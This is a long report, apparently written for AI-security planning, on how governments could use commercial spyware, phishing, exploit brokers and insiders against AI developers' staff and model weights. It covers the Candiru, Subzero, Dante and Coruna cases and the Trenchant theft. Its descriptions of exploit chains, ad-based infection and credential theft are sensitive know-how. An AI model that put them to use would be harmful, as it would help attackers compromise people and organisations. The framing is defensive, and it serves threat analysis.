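An AI developer can block most of this phishing by requiring hardware security keys, small devices that employees plug into a computer or tap against a phone to log in. When an employee registers a key with a website, the key creates a secret for that site alone. At each login, the browser sends the key the site's address, and the key uses the matching secret to sign a one-time challenge. An imitation login page has a different address, so the key won't produce a signature that works on the real site. The employee may still type a password into the imitation page, but the password won't open the account without the key.

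Login codes sent by text message give less protection. A target who believes the page is real will type in the code too, and the attacker can pass it to the real site before it expires. Evilginx, a free phishing tool that Google says many hack-for-hire groups use, can automate this.

A campaign like Dark Basin's would probably collect passwords it couldn't use if the target company required keys for every login and allowed no weaker alternative. This is an inference from how the keys work, not from a known attack by one of these firms. Requiring keys matters most for the accounts that control servers, because an administrator's cloud login could bring a thief much closer to a model's weights than a researcher's mailbox would. Google found that the Indian hackers active in the Gulf had also phished accounts at Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power.

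Keys don't help much if the attacker gets malicious software onto the employee's computer, because the software can use accounts that are already open. Appin had malicious code as well as phishing pages, and Rathore described infecting one target with a picture she clicked on. An attacker might also persuade the company's help desk to register a new key.

Personal accounts are an easier target. Google advises people at high risk to turn on its Advanced Protection programme, which requires a security key or a passkey, a similar login method. An employer can give its staff keys to use at home, but can't easily check that they use them and has even less influence over their families.

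A researcher's private mailbox might hold a draft they sent home, a photo of a whiteboard or a conversation with a former colleague about what worked. The mailbox would also help a government prepare other attacks. Travel bookings could reveal when the researcher will be somewhere the government can reach them, and it could use evidence of debts or an affair for blackmail.

The developer's outside lawyers and investors may be more exposed than its own staff, and BellTroX often targeted people in both professions. In a lawsuit over trade secrets, a company's lawyers may need written descriptions of the methods it wants to protect. The company can ask the law firm to use security keys, but it doesn't run the firm's email.

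## Candiru, DSIRF and Memento Labs: commercial spyware for office computers

Security keys offer little protection once an attacker controls an employee's computer. Most well-known commercial spyware infects phones, but an AI developer's code and server credentials are more likely to be on a laptop or workstation.

Some vendors also sell spyware for office computers. Investigators have analysed three such products for Windows: one from the Israeli company Candiru, Subzero from the Austrian company DSIRF, and Dante from Memento Labs, the Italian successor to Hacking Team.

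### Candiru's Windows spyware

Candiru, founded in 2014, sells only to governments. Citizen Lab's *Hooking Candiru* (2021) describes how researchers obtained a copy of its Windows spyware. They used internet traffic data to find a computer in Western Europe that they suspected was infected. Its politically active owner let them copy the hard drive, which contained the spyware. Microsoft then found two previously unknown Windows flaws that Candiru had been exploiting, and fixed them in July 2021.

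Microsoft saw at least 100 victims in ten countries and territories. About half were in Palestine, according to Recorded Future's *Tracking Candiru’s DevilsTongue Spyware in Multiple Countries*. The victims included activists, journalists, politicians, academics and embassy staff, much the same kinds of people that governments target with phone spyware.

The spyware copies files, messages saved in the desktop version of Signal, and passwords and cookies from the victim's browsers. Websites use cookies to recognise someone who has already logged in, so an attacker who steals one may be able to use the account without a password or a security key. The spyware can also send messages from the victim's accounts, which would make a malicious link sent to a colleague convincing.

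In a leaked proposal, Candiru offered unlimited infection attempts and the ability to monitor ten devices at a time for €16 million. That is €1.6 million per device, more than twice what Intellexa asked per device for Predator in 2021. But 15 more devices and one more country added only €1.5 million, so most of the price was for the basic system. For a further €1.5 million, Candiru would add a remote shell, which lets the customer run any command or program on the target's computer.

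Researchers have identified several likely customers. Uzbekistan's security service reportedly tested the spyware on computers running antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian security company, and used an official government domain to control it. In 2025 Recorded Future was tracking eight groups of Candiru-related servers and linked some of them to Hungary, Saudi Arabia, Indonesia and Azerbaijan. *Der Trojaner kam per Online-Werbung* (Meineck and Dachwitz, 2026) reports that Daniel Freund, a German member of the European Parliament, suspects Hungarian intelligence was behind a 2024 attempt to infect his device.

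There is less evidence of attacks on companies. In 2021 the security firm ESET found that attackers had tampered with the websites of aerospace firms in Italy and South Africa, in a campaign it tentatively linked to Candiru. Attackers do this to infect selected visitors to a site, so the firms may not have been the target. Citizen Lab also found Candiru-linked domains that imitated Zoom, Lenovo and Y Combinator, the Silicon Valley start-up investor. The names were evidently meant as bait, but the domains don't show who received the links.

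The leaked proposal listed the United States, Russia, China, Israel and Iran as countries where the product would not operate. Microsoft nevertheless found victims in Israel and Iran. Elies Campo, a Catalan technologist, also received an email with a Candiru link while living in the United States and using an American SIM card.

### Infection through online ads

Candiru's customers can now infect a device without persuading the target to click. Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection* (2026) describes how attackers used online advertisements to infect devices at the news network Al Jazeera. The report was the first public confirmation that spyware vendors' customers had used this method, which was previously known from leaked documents such as Intellexa's description of its Aladdin system.

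An Israeli advertising company, Discover-Tech, placed the ads. The Hacker News' *Citizen Lab Traces Zero-Click Candiru Spyware Infections at Al Jazeera* (2026) explains that each ad contained a small piece of code that sent the device's advertising ID and internet address to Discover-Tech's server. If the device belonged to a target, the server replied with attack code. Other devices received an ordinary ad, so the advertising networks had nothing harmful to detect.

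The attackers targeted at least 45 Al Jazeera devices, apparently Windows computers, in 2024 and 2025. Some news reports say they infected all 45, but EconoTimes' *Citizen Lab Links Discover-Tech Ads to Candiru Spyware Attacks* (2026) says this is not a count of confirmed infections. Citizen Lab linked the attacks to Candiru with high confidence, partly because a file from one attack resembled the spyware it had analysed in 2021. It did not name the government responsible or recover the exploit that broke into the browser or app.

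Discover-Tech's customers could select targets by IP address. People in the same office often share a few addresses, so a government could use this method against an AI developer's staff without knowing their names. It would still need an exploit that worked on their browsers, and using a valuable one on a whole office would make discovery more likely. The developer could reduce its exposure by blocking ads on work computers.

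Smalley (2026), in *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say*, reports evidence that the ads also appeared on NATO and US Defense Department networks, but nobody has said how many devices there were compromised, if any. Google cut Discover-Tech off from its ad exchanges in October 2026. By then, Candiru had sold its assets to an American investment firm, which moved them to a new company that US sanctions do not cover.

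### Subzero at law firms, banks and consultancies

Subzero's victims look more like targets of business espionage. Microsoft's *Untangling KNOTWEED* (2022) says the company found the spyware in 2021 and 2022, and that the victims included law firms, banks and strategic consultancies in countries such as Austria, Britain and Panama. Microsoft did not say how many victims there were.

DSIRF advertised its services to multinational companies in technology, retail, energy and finance. It offered background research on people and businesses, and "red teams" of hackers, whom a company hires to test its defences by attacking it. One victim of DSIRF's tools told Microsoft that it had not commissioned any such test. A test would be an innocent explanation for finding the tools on a bank's computers.

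Strong technical evidence connects Subzero to DSIRF. Some of the servers that controlled the malware led back to the company, and one malicious file carried a valid digital signature issued to "DSIRF GmbH". In one attack, the hackers used a GitHub account associated with the company.

In May 2022 the attackers emailed a victim a PDF that exploited a flaw in Adobe Reader. Reader opens documents in a sandbox, so the attackers used a second flaw, a Windows zero-day, to escape it and take full control of the computer. Microsoft never obtained the PDF, but thought the Adobe flaw was probably a zero-day too. Attackers had used a similar chain of one Adobe flaw and two Windows flaws in 2021.

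Another attack used an Excel file disguised as a real estate document. It contained a macro, a small program inside the spreadsheet, with malicious code hidden among harmless passages from the Kama Sutra. A macro can install spyware without exploiting any flaw if the user or the company's settings allow it to run. This makes office computers cheaper to attack than phones, at least where employees can still open such files.

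Once installed, Subzero's main component ran only in the computer's memory, which made it harder to detect. It could record keystrokes, take screenshots, copy files and run commands. A separate tool called PassLib collected passwords from browsers, email programs and Windows itself. The attackers then used a server linked to DSIRF to try to log in with stolen passwords and read victims' email. Microsoft does not say whether this worked. It recommends requiring a second proof of identity at login, which would probably have blocked many such attempts.

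Nobody has publicly identified the customer behind these attacks. Microsoft thinks DSIRF may have sold Subzero to others and run some attacks for clients, because some of the attacks used servers linked to the company.

The customer may not have been a government. An intelligence service or tax authority might want documents from a bank or a law firm in Panama, but so might the other side in a lawsuit. The Subzero case therefore shows that commercial spyware can get into well-resourced professional firms, but not that a mid-tier state has bought it for that purpose.

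### Forum invitations sent to Russian researchers

The Dante case has a stronger link to a government. Kaspersky's *Mem3nt0 mori* describes a wave of infections the company detected in Russia in March 2025. The attackers sent emails disguised as invitations to the Primakov Readings, a Russian forum on politics and economics. They targeted universities, research centres, media outlets, government organisations and financial institutions. Kaspersky did not publish the number of victims.

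Each email contained a personal link that worked only for a short time. If the target opened it in Chrome or a similar browser, the site checked that the visitor was a person and not an automated security scan, then delivered the exploits. Kaspersky did not recover the exploit that first ran code in the browser, but it captured a zero-day that escaped Chrome's sandbox.

The flaw was unusually simple. Windows programs can use a placeholder value that means "the part of the program now running". The exploit, confined to the sandbox, sent this placeholder to Chrome's main process to be passed along. There, the placeholder referred to the main process itself, so the exploit received access to part of that process, which the attackers used to install their malware. Google fixed the flaw after Kaspersky reported it, and Firefox's developers found and fixed a similar one.

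The malware, which Kaspersky named LeetAgent, recorded keystrokes and ran commands. By default it also searched for Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files, which would suit an attacker interested in policy research. At an AI developer, this default search would miss source code but find any design documents and slides saved on the computer. The operators could also instruct the malware to read other files, and they often downloaded extra tools, including Rclone, a program for copying files to cloud storage.

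Kaspersky did not see Dante in the March campaign. It traced LeetAgent back to 2022 and found earlier attacks on organisations and individuals in Russia and Belarus. In some of these attacks, LeetAgent had launched a more advanced program. The researchers removed several layers of protection from that program and found the name "Dante" in its code. Memento Labs had presented a product with that name at a surveillance trade conference in 2023. The program also shared code with older spyware from Hacking Team, which at least 20 countries had used by 2014, according to The Record.

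The March exploit and its loader shared code with Dante, so Kaspersky concluded that the attackers had used Memento's tools in that campaign too. This inference is reasonable but less certain than the identification of Dante.

Memento's chief executive, Paolo Lezzi, confirmed that the Windows spyware Dante was the company's product and blamed a government customer for exposing it. In an interview excerpted in Briefly's *CEO of spyware maker Memento Labs confirms one of its government customers*, Lezzi said the customer had used an outdated version, and added, "I thought [the government customer] didn't even use it anymore". He was not sure which customer it was. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Memento Labs alleged spyware use in Belarus and Russia* reports that he implied Memento had fewer than 100 customers.

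The invitation was in fluent Russian, but Kaspersky took mistakes in the group's other attacks as a sign that its members were not native speakers. That does little to identify the group, because many governments have an interest in Russian institutions. Of the three cases, this is the closest to what an AI developer might face, because a government customer of a spyware vendor appears to have attacked research organisations, using an exploit for an up-to-date browser and bait suited to their staff.

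### From one computer to the rest of the network

Someone who controls an employee's computer can usually see and do whatever that employee can. At an AI developer, an engineer's laptop may hold the code for a training run, and its browser may be logged in to the company's internal documents. The attacker can take both without breaking into another machine.

Moving through the company's network takes more work. The attacker has to find other machines, get credentials that work on them or exploit flaws in them, and look for accounts with wider access. For example, an attacker might wait for an IT administrator to log in to the infected laptop to fix a problem, then steal the administrator's password and use it on a server. The attacker may have to repeat this several times, and each new login gives the defenders another chance to notice. The route from a workstation to a model's weights also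 depends on how the developer restricts access to the servers that hold them.

The three cases include no documented example of an attacker moving from one computer to others on a company's network. The Subzero case comes closest. Its operators tried stolen passwords on email accounts, and on some computers they changed a setting so that Windows would keep login passwords in readable form, which would expose the password of anyone who later logged in, including an administrator. DSIRF also had a tool called Mex, which bundled red-team programs copied from GitHub. Red teams often test whole networks, so some of these programs may have been meant for moving between computers, but Microsoft does not describe anyone using them that way.

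The attackers seem to have infected devices at Al Jazeera separately, rather than spreading the spyware through its network. The Hacker News reports that the logs from infected devices all showed the same sequence, starting with contact with a Discover-Tech ad server.

Customers could probably go further with these companies' products. Candiru's remote shell would let a skilled team run its own tools for exploring a network. Microsoft said in 2021 that Candiru's products generally let customers hack network infrastructure as well as computers and phones. But it said the customers ran the operations themselves, so a government without experienced operators might not get much use from the shell. DSIRF, which was apparently willing to do some of the hacking itself, would suit such a government better.

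The lack of documented cases is only moderate evidence that such attacks are rare. Microsoft and Kaspersky mainly published details that help others detect the malware, and a bank or law firm has little reason to reveal how far an intruder got. Kaspersky's data also comes mostly from computers that run its software.

The operating system could be another obstacle. Investigators recovered Windows spyware in all three cases, while many software engineers use Macs and many servers run Linux. But Candiru reportedly offered spyware for Macs too, and an attacker wouldn't need spyware on a Linux server if they could log in to it from an engineer's infected laptop with the engineer's credentials.

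To defend work computers, an employer can install security software that records which programs run and which servers they contact. It can usually see much less of what happens on an employee's own phone. Kaspersky's software captured nearly every main stage of the March 2025 attack, including a zero-day that Google did not yet know about.

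## Coruna: an iPhone exploit kit that passed from a vendor's customer to others

Memento Labs blamed its exposure on a customer still using an outdated version of its spyware. Old attack tools can also end up with people who never dealt with the company that made them. The best-documented example is Coruna, an exploit kit for iPhones that three separate groups used in 2025. An exploit kit combines exploits with software that checks each device visiting a web page and picks the exploits likely to work on it.

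### From a spyware customer to criminals

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces the kit to February 2025, when Google captured parts of an exploit chain that a surveillance company's customer was using in highly targeted attacks. Google did not name the company or the customer. It identified the browser flaw, which Apple had already fixed in January 2024 with iOS 17.3.

In summer 2025 Google found the same kit on many hacked Ukrainian websites, including online shops and sites for local services and industrial equipment. The sites loaded a hidden frame that attacked only selected iPhone users in one area. Google attributes these attacks to a suspected Russian espionage group.

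By the end of the year, the kit was on very many fake Chinese websites, mostly about finance. One imitated a cryptocurrency exchange and urged visitors to open it on an Apple device. These sites attacked iPhones anywhere in the world, and Google linked them to a criminal group operating from China. In one case the criminals mistakenly published a test version of the kit, which revealed the developers' own names for the exploits and apparently for the kit itself.

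Unlike ordinary spyware, the software that the criminals installed searched the phone's notes for terms such as "bank account" and for the word sequences that restore a cryptocurrency wallet. It could also load modules aimed at 18 apps, nearly all of them wallets. Its log messages were in Chinese, while the comments in the exploits were in native English, so different people probably wrote the software and the exploits.

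Google doesn't know how the kit changed hands, but thinks its history suggests "an active market for 'second hand' zero-day exploits". That is plausible, but the kit could also have been stolen or leaked once and then copied for free. No public evidence shows whether any of the three groups paid for Coruna, or how much.

### Why old exploits still work

Coruna contained 23 exploits, which made up five complete chains. Together they covered iOS versions from 13.0 to 17.2.1, released in September 2019 and December 2023 respectively.

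Each chain started with a flaw in WebKit, the engine that Safari uses to display web pages. The next exploit got past pointer authentication, a feature of Apple's chips that makes it harder to hijack a running program. Others escaped the browser's sandbox, took control of the kernel and defeated an extra layer of protection around it. Five of the 23 exploits were for WebKit, each for a different range of iOS versions, and together they covered every version the kit could attack.

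Apple had patched all the flaws by the time Google saw Coruna use them, according to Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026). But a patch protects only the phones that install it, and some people put off updates for months or keep phones too old for the latest version. Exploits that fail on most phones can still be useful to a government watching a large number of people, or to a criminal willing to steal from anyone.

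The kit failed on current versions of iOS because it had no working WebKit exploit for iOS 17.3 or later, which it needed to start an attack. Until iOS 17.5, Apple had not fixed another flaw that the kit used near the end of an exploit chain. At least until then, someone with a new WebKit exploit could have combined it with that later step. Google warns that attackers can reuse the kit's techniques in this way with newly discovered flaws.

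Criminals have since added other kits to reach newer phones. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) describes an advertising operation that sends each iPhone to one of four kits depending on its iOS version. Coruna handles the oldest phones. DarkSword, a newer kit for iOS 18.4 to 18.7, has a similar history, since its earlier users included customers of a Turkish surveillance vendor and the same suspected Russian group. The other two, SilkPath and GhostWave, are meant for phones that Coruna and DarkSword can't infect. Some of their files were missing from the operation's leaked code, so it is unclear how well they work.

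Roshan and Stein, of the advertising security company Confiant, linked the operation to more than 480 web domains between May and November 2026. It targeted people in over 47 countries. A separate campaign hid the two older kits behind at least 3,821 Philippine casino sites, according to ThreatRoundup's *3,821 Philippine Casino Sites Hide an iPhone Exploit Frame* (2026). Those sites did not attack phones running iOS 26.

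On November 30, WhatsApp said it would require users with vulnerable versions of iOS to update. It did not name the malware behind the decision, but The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS as Website-Based Malware Attacks* (2026) gives Coruna and DarkSword as the likely reason.

### Lockdown Mode

Coruna also stopped if the phone was in Lockdown Mode. This setting restricts features that attackers often exploit, including some web technologies, so some sites and apps work less well.

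Google Threat Intelligence Group does not explain why the developers included this check. The exploits may have depended on features that Lockdown Mode turns off. The developers may also have wanted to avoid people who expect to be attacked, because a failed attempt could leave evidence for researchers to find. The kit also stopped in private browsing, which does much less to protect a phone from exploits, so caution was probably at least part of the reason.

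If caution was the only reason, an attacker who badly wanted one person's data could remove the check and try anyway. Google still recommends Lockdown Mode for people who cannot update their phones. Either a current version of iOS or Lockdown Mode would have protected an AI developer's staff from the kit that Google analysed.

### Clues in the code

Two of the flaws that Coruna exploits had been used as zero-days in Operation Triangulation, a spyware campaign that Kaspersky discovered after noticing suspicious traffic from iPhones on its office Wi-Fi. That alone does not show much about who made Coruna, because the details of both flaws had long been public and other researchers had written their own exploits for them.

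Kaspersky's *Coruna* therefore compared the code and found that the kit's exploit for these flaws was an updated version of the one used in Triangulation, with added checks for iOS 17.2 and for processors released in autumn 2023. That exploit did not need the checks, because Apple had already fixed the flaws in iOS 16.5, but Coruna's five kernel exploits shared the same source code, and some of the newer ones did need them. Kaspersky concluded that the kit had a single design and was probably a later version of the framework behind at least part of Triangulation.

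This is good evidence that someone with the original source code kept developing it after Kaspersky exposed the campaign. It doesn't identify the developer, and Kaspersky didn't name one.

The mobile security company iVerify, which found the kit independently of Google, said it had "some evidence that this tool is a leaked US government framework", as quoted by PC Gamer. It pointed to similarities with earlier tools from groups affiliated with the US government. Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) also presents an American origin as a possibility. The native English in the code is only weak evidence for this, since exploit developers work in other English-speaking countries too.

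### The theft from Trenchant

If Coruna was American, a theft at the US defence contractor L3Harris might explain how it reached a Russian group. L3Harris owns Trenchant, which develops zero-day exploits and other hacking tools for the US government and its allies. In October 2025 Peter Williams, an Australian who had run Trenchant, pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight exploit components and selling them to a Russian broker. The US Treasury later identified the buyer as Operation Zero, which advertises to the Russian government.

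According to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, Williams contacted the broker in April 2022 under the name John Taylor and agreed to sell a first exploit for about $240,000 in cryptocurrency. He copied code from Trenchant's secure networks in Washington and Sydney to a portable drive, moved the code to his own computer and removed anything that identified him or the company.

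The contracts generally promised a first payment once the broker confirmed that the code worked, and more if it kept working. In December 2023, Williams agreed to sell one tool for $2 million. In another deal, he offered at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. The contracts were worth more than $4 million in total, but the court records confirm only about $1.3 million in payments.

Trenchant learned in October 2024 that a foreign broker had part of one of its products. Williams became general manager that month, and the company had him oversee the internal investigation. Trenchant later fired one of his subordinates. According to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, prosecutors said Williams stood by while the man took the blame. In June 2025, Williams agreed to another sale, for $500,000, although he knew the FBI was investigating. He confessed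 in August 2025, when agents confronted him with their evidence.

On February 24, 2026, a federal judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Prosecutors had sought nine years. Zero Day reports that the court later ordered him to pay $10 million in restitution, on top of $1.3 million under his plea agreement. Prosecutors had asked for $35 million, a figure based on Williams's estimate of what two of the tools were worth to Trenchant.

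The case fits parts of Coruna's history. Trenchant made this kind of tool, a Russian broker bought some of its products, and a suspected Russian espionage group had Coruna by summer 2025. The developers apparently last updated the kit at the end of 2023, and Williams was still selling after that.

But the court records don't identify the eight components, so we can't confirm from them that any came from Coruna. Williams also sold the tools under separate contracts, whereas Coruna was a single framework with 23 exploits. This is a weak objection to the theft being the source, because one "component" could contain several exploits. A stronger objection is that Google saw Coruna with a surveillance company's customer before it saw the kit in Russian hands, and nobody has publicly explained how that customer got it. The theft is a plausible source for Coruna, but the public evidence does not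 establish it.

Williams's method matters for AI developers regardless of what he stole. Trenchant kept its code on a network with no connection to the internet, a stricter arrangement than most AI researchers could work under every day. Williams, a trusted manager, got past that protection for three years with a portable drive. Such a drive can also be large enough to hold a frontier model's weights, though copying them would take much longer than copying a few exploits.

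### Brokers and resellers

Trenchant would never knowingly have sold to Operation Zero. *Mythical Beasts*, an Atlantic Council study (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026), explains how middlemen can get tools to buyers who could not get them directly. Much of its evidence comes from anonymous discussions with people who research this market or work in it.

Brokers, such as Operation Zero, trade mainly in single exploits or parts of them, and sometimes sell to one another. Resellers, such as the companies that sold Pegasus to Mexican agencies, usually obtain the rights to a finished product, and may put their own name on it or add training and technical support.

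Resellers often help a willing vendor avoid a legal or political obstacle. Bangladesh bans direct trade with Israel, but in 2018 it obtained Israeli-made surveillance technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand. In 2021 it bought equipment from an Intellexa company through a Swiss firm operating out of the British Virgin Islands. The Israeli vendor Quadream used a separate company, InReach, to promote its products outside Israel and get around export controls. In Mexico, resellers wrote vague contracts that hid both Pegasus and NSO's involvement. These vendors do not seem to have objected to the customers.

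Even when a maker does refuse a buyer, a broker can supply that buyer, because an exploit is information and its seller can keep a copy. Once Williams had sold the Trenchant tools, neither he nor Trenchant could control where they went. US officials say Operation Zero resold some to at least one unauthorised user, whom they have not named. Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians, but he kept selling.

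Participants in the Atlantic Council discussions said some brokers and resellers sell the same exploit to several vendors. A government that pays for an exclusive exploit may have no way to check that it is the only buyer.

Middlemen also raise prices. Several participants said each broker adds 10–15%, so an exploit that passes through three brokers would cost about 33–52% more than the original seller charged. A reseller added nearly $1.5 million to the price of Pegasus for Poland's anti-corruption bureau. These markups can make the best tools too expensive for smaller governments. An old exploit should sell for much less, because the seller cannot promise that it will work on a current phone, but there are no public prices for second-hand kits to confirm this.

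Participants said that outdated tools continue to circulate and become easier to detect as more people use them. Roberts and colleagues see Memento's case as a sign that vendors lose control once intermediaries are involved, but Memento's chief executive did not blame a reseller.

### What sanctioned states can get

Operation Zero has little reason to refuse governments under sanctions, unlike spyware vendors that want Western investors or access to American technology. On the day of Williams's sentencing, the United States sanctioned the broker, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and five associated people and companies. According to Zero Day, the companies included one in the UAE that Zelenyuk controls and another broker operating in the UAE and Uzbekistan. One of the people was a suspected member of Trickbot, a criminal gang that has attacked American hospitals with ransomware.

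The sanctions make it riskier for researchers in the United States to sell to these brokers. They do much less to prevent sales between a foreign broker and a sanctioned government, especially if the buyer pays in cryptocurrency. A broker can also trade through a new company that is not yet on the sanctions list.

With an old kit like Coruna, a sanctioned government could still spy on dissidents, soldiers or officials who don't update their phones. Even Russia, which has some of the world's best hackers, apparently found such a kit useful. The attacks may have been harder to trace because other groups had the same code.

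A second-hand buyer would have more work than a Pegasus customer, because it would have to provide everything except the exploits and could not count on the developer to replace those that Apple had blocked. But the criminals who used Coruna built their own theft software, and Google thought an AI model might have written some of the comments in that software's code. A government with a small technical team could probably build its own software too.

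Even if an AI developer's staff keep their phones updated, an old kit might still work on their relatives' and former colleagues' phones. Fresh exploits from a broker are more dangerous. The tools Williams stole were commercially valuable when he sold them, and some of his contracts included continued support. A sanctioned government able to pay a few million dollars might therefore get current exploits through a broker, even if every established spyware vendor refused to deal with it.

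## Suspected phone attacks on people at an AI company

No public case shows a mid-tier state using purchased tools against a frontier AI developer. The closest is a disputed report from June 2025 by the mobile security company iVerify, which later found Coruna independently of Google. iVerify (2025) said someone may have attacked the iPhones of people connected with political campaigns, media organisations, AI companies and governments in the United States and the European Union. Apple denies there was an attack, and the little evidence about the attacker points to China.

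### A rare crash on a few phones

iVerify's software collects crash logs, the records an iPhone writes automatically when a program fails. An exploit can crash the program it attacks, so an unusual crash may be a trace of one. Between April 2024 and January 2025, iVerify collected logs from nearly 50,000 phones. In late 2024 it noticed strange crashes in imagent, the program that handles iMessage traffic.

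iVerify's *What’s in a (Nick)name* traces the crashes to a feature that lets people share a display name and photo with their contacts. Before iOS 18.3, one part of imagent could change the stored names and photos while another part was still reading them. If several updates arrived in quick succession, imagent might try to use memory that it had already released. Usually that would only make it crash. But an attacker who could control the contents of that memory might be able to run code on the phone without the target tapping anything.

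iVerify thought that, besides exploiting this flaw, an attacker would have had to work out the phone's memory layout, which iOS randomises. In iVerify's tests, an update got through only if the sender and recipient had already been in contact. The company couldn't say exactly what had caused the crashes.

These crashes made up 0.0016% of the logs, according to the data in iVerify's technical report. The report's text gives a figure of less than 0.001%, and the company's public statement gives 0.0001%. The crash was rare by all three figures, but the inconsistency is unfortunate because the argument depends so much on rarity.

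iVerify believed that someone had targeted six phones. It said four had clear signs of the crash and two had clear signs of successful exploitation. The two groups probably overlap, because the technical report describes signs of success on at least one phone that also had the crash. Axios' *Researchers uncover possible iPhone spyware campaign inside U.S.* counts three phones with unusual crashes, not four.

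The most suspicious evidence comes from one phone's backup, which records when folders change. About 20 seconds after imagent crashed, several folders for message attachments changed, and iVerify later found them empty. Much the same thing happened 80 days later. No surviving messages matched the folders. Attackers have deleted their traces in a similar way in confirmed spyware cases, but iVerify accepts that the changes could have a harmless explanation.

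Another of the phones belonged to a senior EU government official. Apple sent the official a threat notification about 30 days after the crash.

iVerify did not find spyware on any of the phones. It had "moderate confidence" that the crashes came from targeted attempts at exploitation.

### Apple's reply

Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, said the company had thoroughly analysed iVerify's information and strongly disagreed. Apple's data from iPhones pointed to a "conventional software bug", which it had fixed in iOS 18.3. SecurityWeek's *iMessage Zero-Click Attacks Suspected in Targeting of High-Value Individuals* also quotes Krstić as saying iVerify had not provided "meaningful technical evidence".

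Apple can probably see crashes on far more phones than iVerify can. If the same crash had appeared regularly on ordinary people's phones, iVerify's case would be much weaker. But Krstić's statement gave no figures, so outsiders can't check whether it did. Both companies also have a commercial interest in the dispute, since Apple sells iPhones partly on their security and iVerify sells protection for phones.

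The warning to the EU official means Apple believed that someone had targeted the official with spyware. The attacker could have used a different flaw, so the warning does not prove Apple wrong.

Some outside experts sided with iVerify. Andrew Hoog, a co-founder of the phone security company NowSecure, found its analysis credible. NowSecure (2025) says the crashes resembled those from earlier zero-click attacks, including the 2021 attack ForcedEntry. Patrick Arvidson, who used to work on phone security at the US National Security Agency, read the report before publication and told NBC News that he expected more such incidents. They could judge iVerify's reasoning, but there is no sign that they had seen Apple's data.

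iVerify's best argument is that the crashes appeared only on the phones of people whom a spy agency might want to target. It says the overwhelming majority of its users are ordinary consumers and employees. Suppose one user in ten was a likely target. If four phones crashed at random, the chance that all four belonged to likely targets would be one in 10,000.

But this assumes that the bug was equally likely to affect everyone. Campaign staff and executives may exchange messages with many more people than most users do, and so receive more updates in quick succession. An ordinary bug would then be more likely to crash their phones. iVerify's category of likely targets included government officials, campaign staff, journalists and technology executives, and it is flexible enough that an analyst could easily add other professions after seeing whose phones had crashed.

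The crashes alone are therefore weak evidence of an attack. The emptied folders make an attack on that one phone more plausible, but they don't prove it.

### Why iVerify suspected China

iVerify said it did not have enough evidence to identify the attacker, but that the circumstantial evidence "could indicate" the Chinese Communist Party. Each victim fitted at least one of three descriptions. Some had already been targets of Chinese hacking, for example by Salt Typhoon, a group that broke into American telecoms companies. Others had business dealings that mattered to the party, or had campaigned against it. Rocky Cole, an iVerify executive, went further and told Axios that Chinese state-linked groups had previously surveilled or hacked the known potential targets.

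This is not strong evidence that China was responsible either. Many governments are interested in people who work in American politics, media and AI, and China's earlier attacks on them don't rule out a later attack by someone else. But no public evidence points to a mid-tier state.

Nobody has identified a commercial vendor. iVerify compared the crashes to those seen in commercial spyware attacks, but a government-developed exploit could crash imagent in the same way. NBC News' *High-profile Americans’ iPhones may have been targeted in hacking campaign* reports that a spokesperson for NSO said it was not involved, which does not rule out other vendors.

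The link to AI is also weak. iVerify's statement refers to "A.I. companies", Axios to a single AI company, and the technical report mostly to technology companies. Nobody has publicly named the company or said what the targeted person did there. The company may not train frontier models.

### Known attacks on AI companies and their staff

The evidence of phishing is clearer. In May 2024 the security company Proofpoint reported that a Chinese-speaking group had emailed fewer than ten people connected with one leading American AI organisation, which it did not name. According to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack*, the hackers used a free email account and pretended to be having trouble with an AI tool. They attached a zip file that supposedly described the problem but contained malware.

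That October, OpenAI said that a suspected China-based group called SweetSpecter had attempted a very similar attack on its employees earlier in the year. The hackers sent emails posing as a ChatGPT user who needed customer support. Malware in the attachment could have taken screenshots and stolen data if an employee had opened it. OpenAI's security systems stopped the emails before they reached employees' work accounts, according to *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (Fiegerman, 2024). The similarities suggest that Proofpoint and OpenAI may have described the same campaign.

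In February 2026 another group that Proofpoint links to China posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked a think tank analyst for comments on the military use of Claude. From July the hackers impersonated two former US officials and invited experts to join a fictitious AI policy panel or help with a Senate report on export controls. Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, reports that they targeted fewer than ten people. Proofpoint thought the hackers wanted to learn how the United States makes AI policy, not to steal technology.

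Hackers have also attacked AI developers' suppliers. In 2026 they stole and auctioned private data from Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit. Other attacks in the same wave gave hackers hidden access to software developers' computers, and Google linked one of the largest to North Korea. North Korea is under heavy sanctions but has capable hackers, so it has less need to buy tools.

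In October 2026 US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer, a citizen of Saudi Arabia, which buys spyware, with secretly installing a recording device in a conference room, according to SecurityWeek's *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that OpenAI had found the device around September 30 in one of its San Francisco offices. The engineer's nationality is not evidence that the Saudi government was involved. If the government was involved, it would have relied mainly on an insider rather than on hacking tools it could buy.

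AI companies seem quite worried about insiders. In documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that people using false identities had applied for jobs there, that it expected more to do so, and that state-backed groups could pressure existing staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has recruited people from the intelligence services to watch for such risks, and that Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter.

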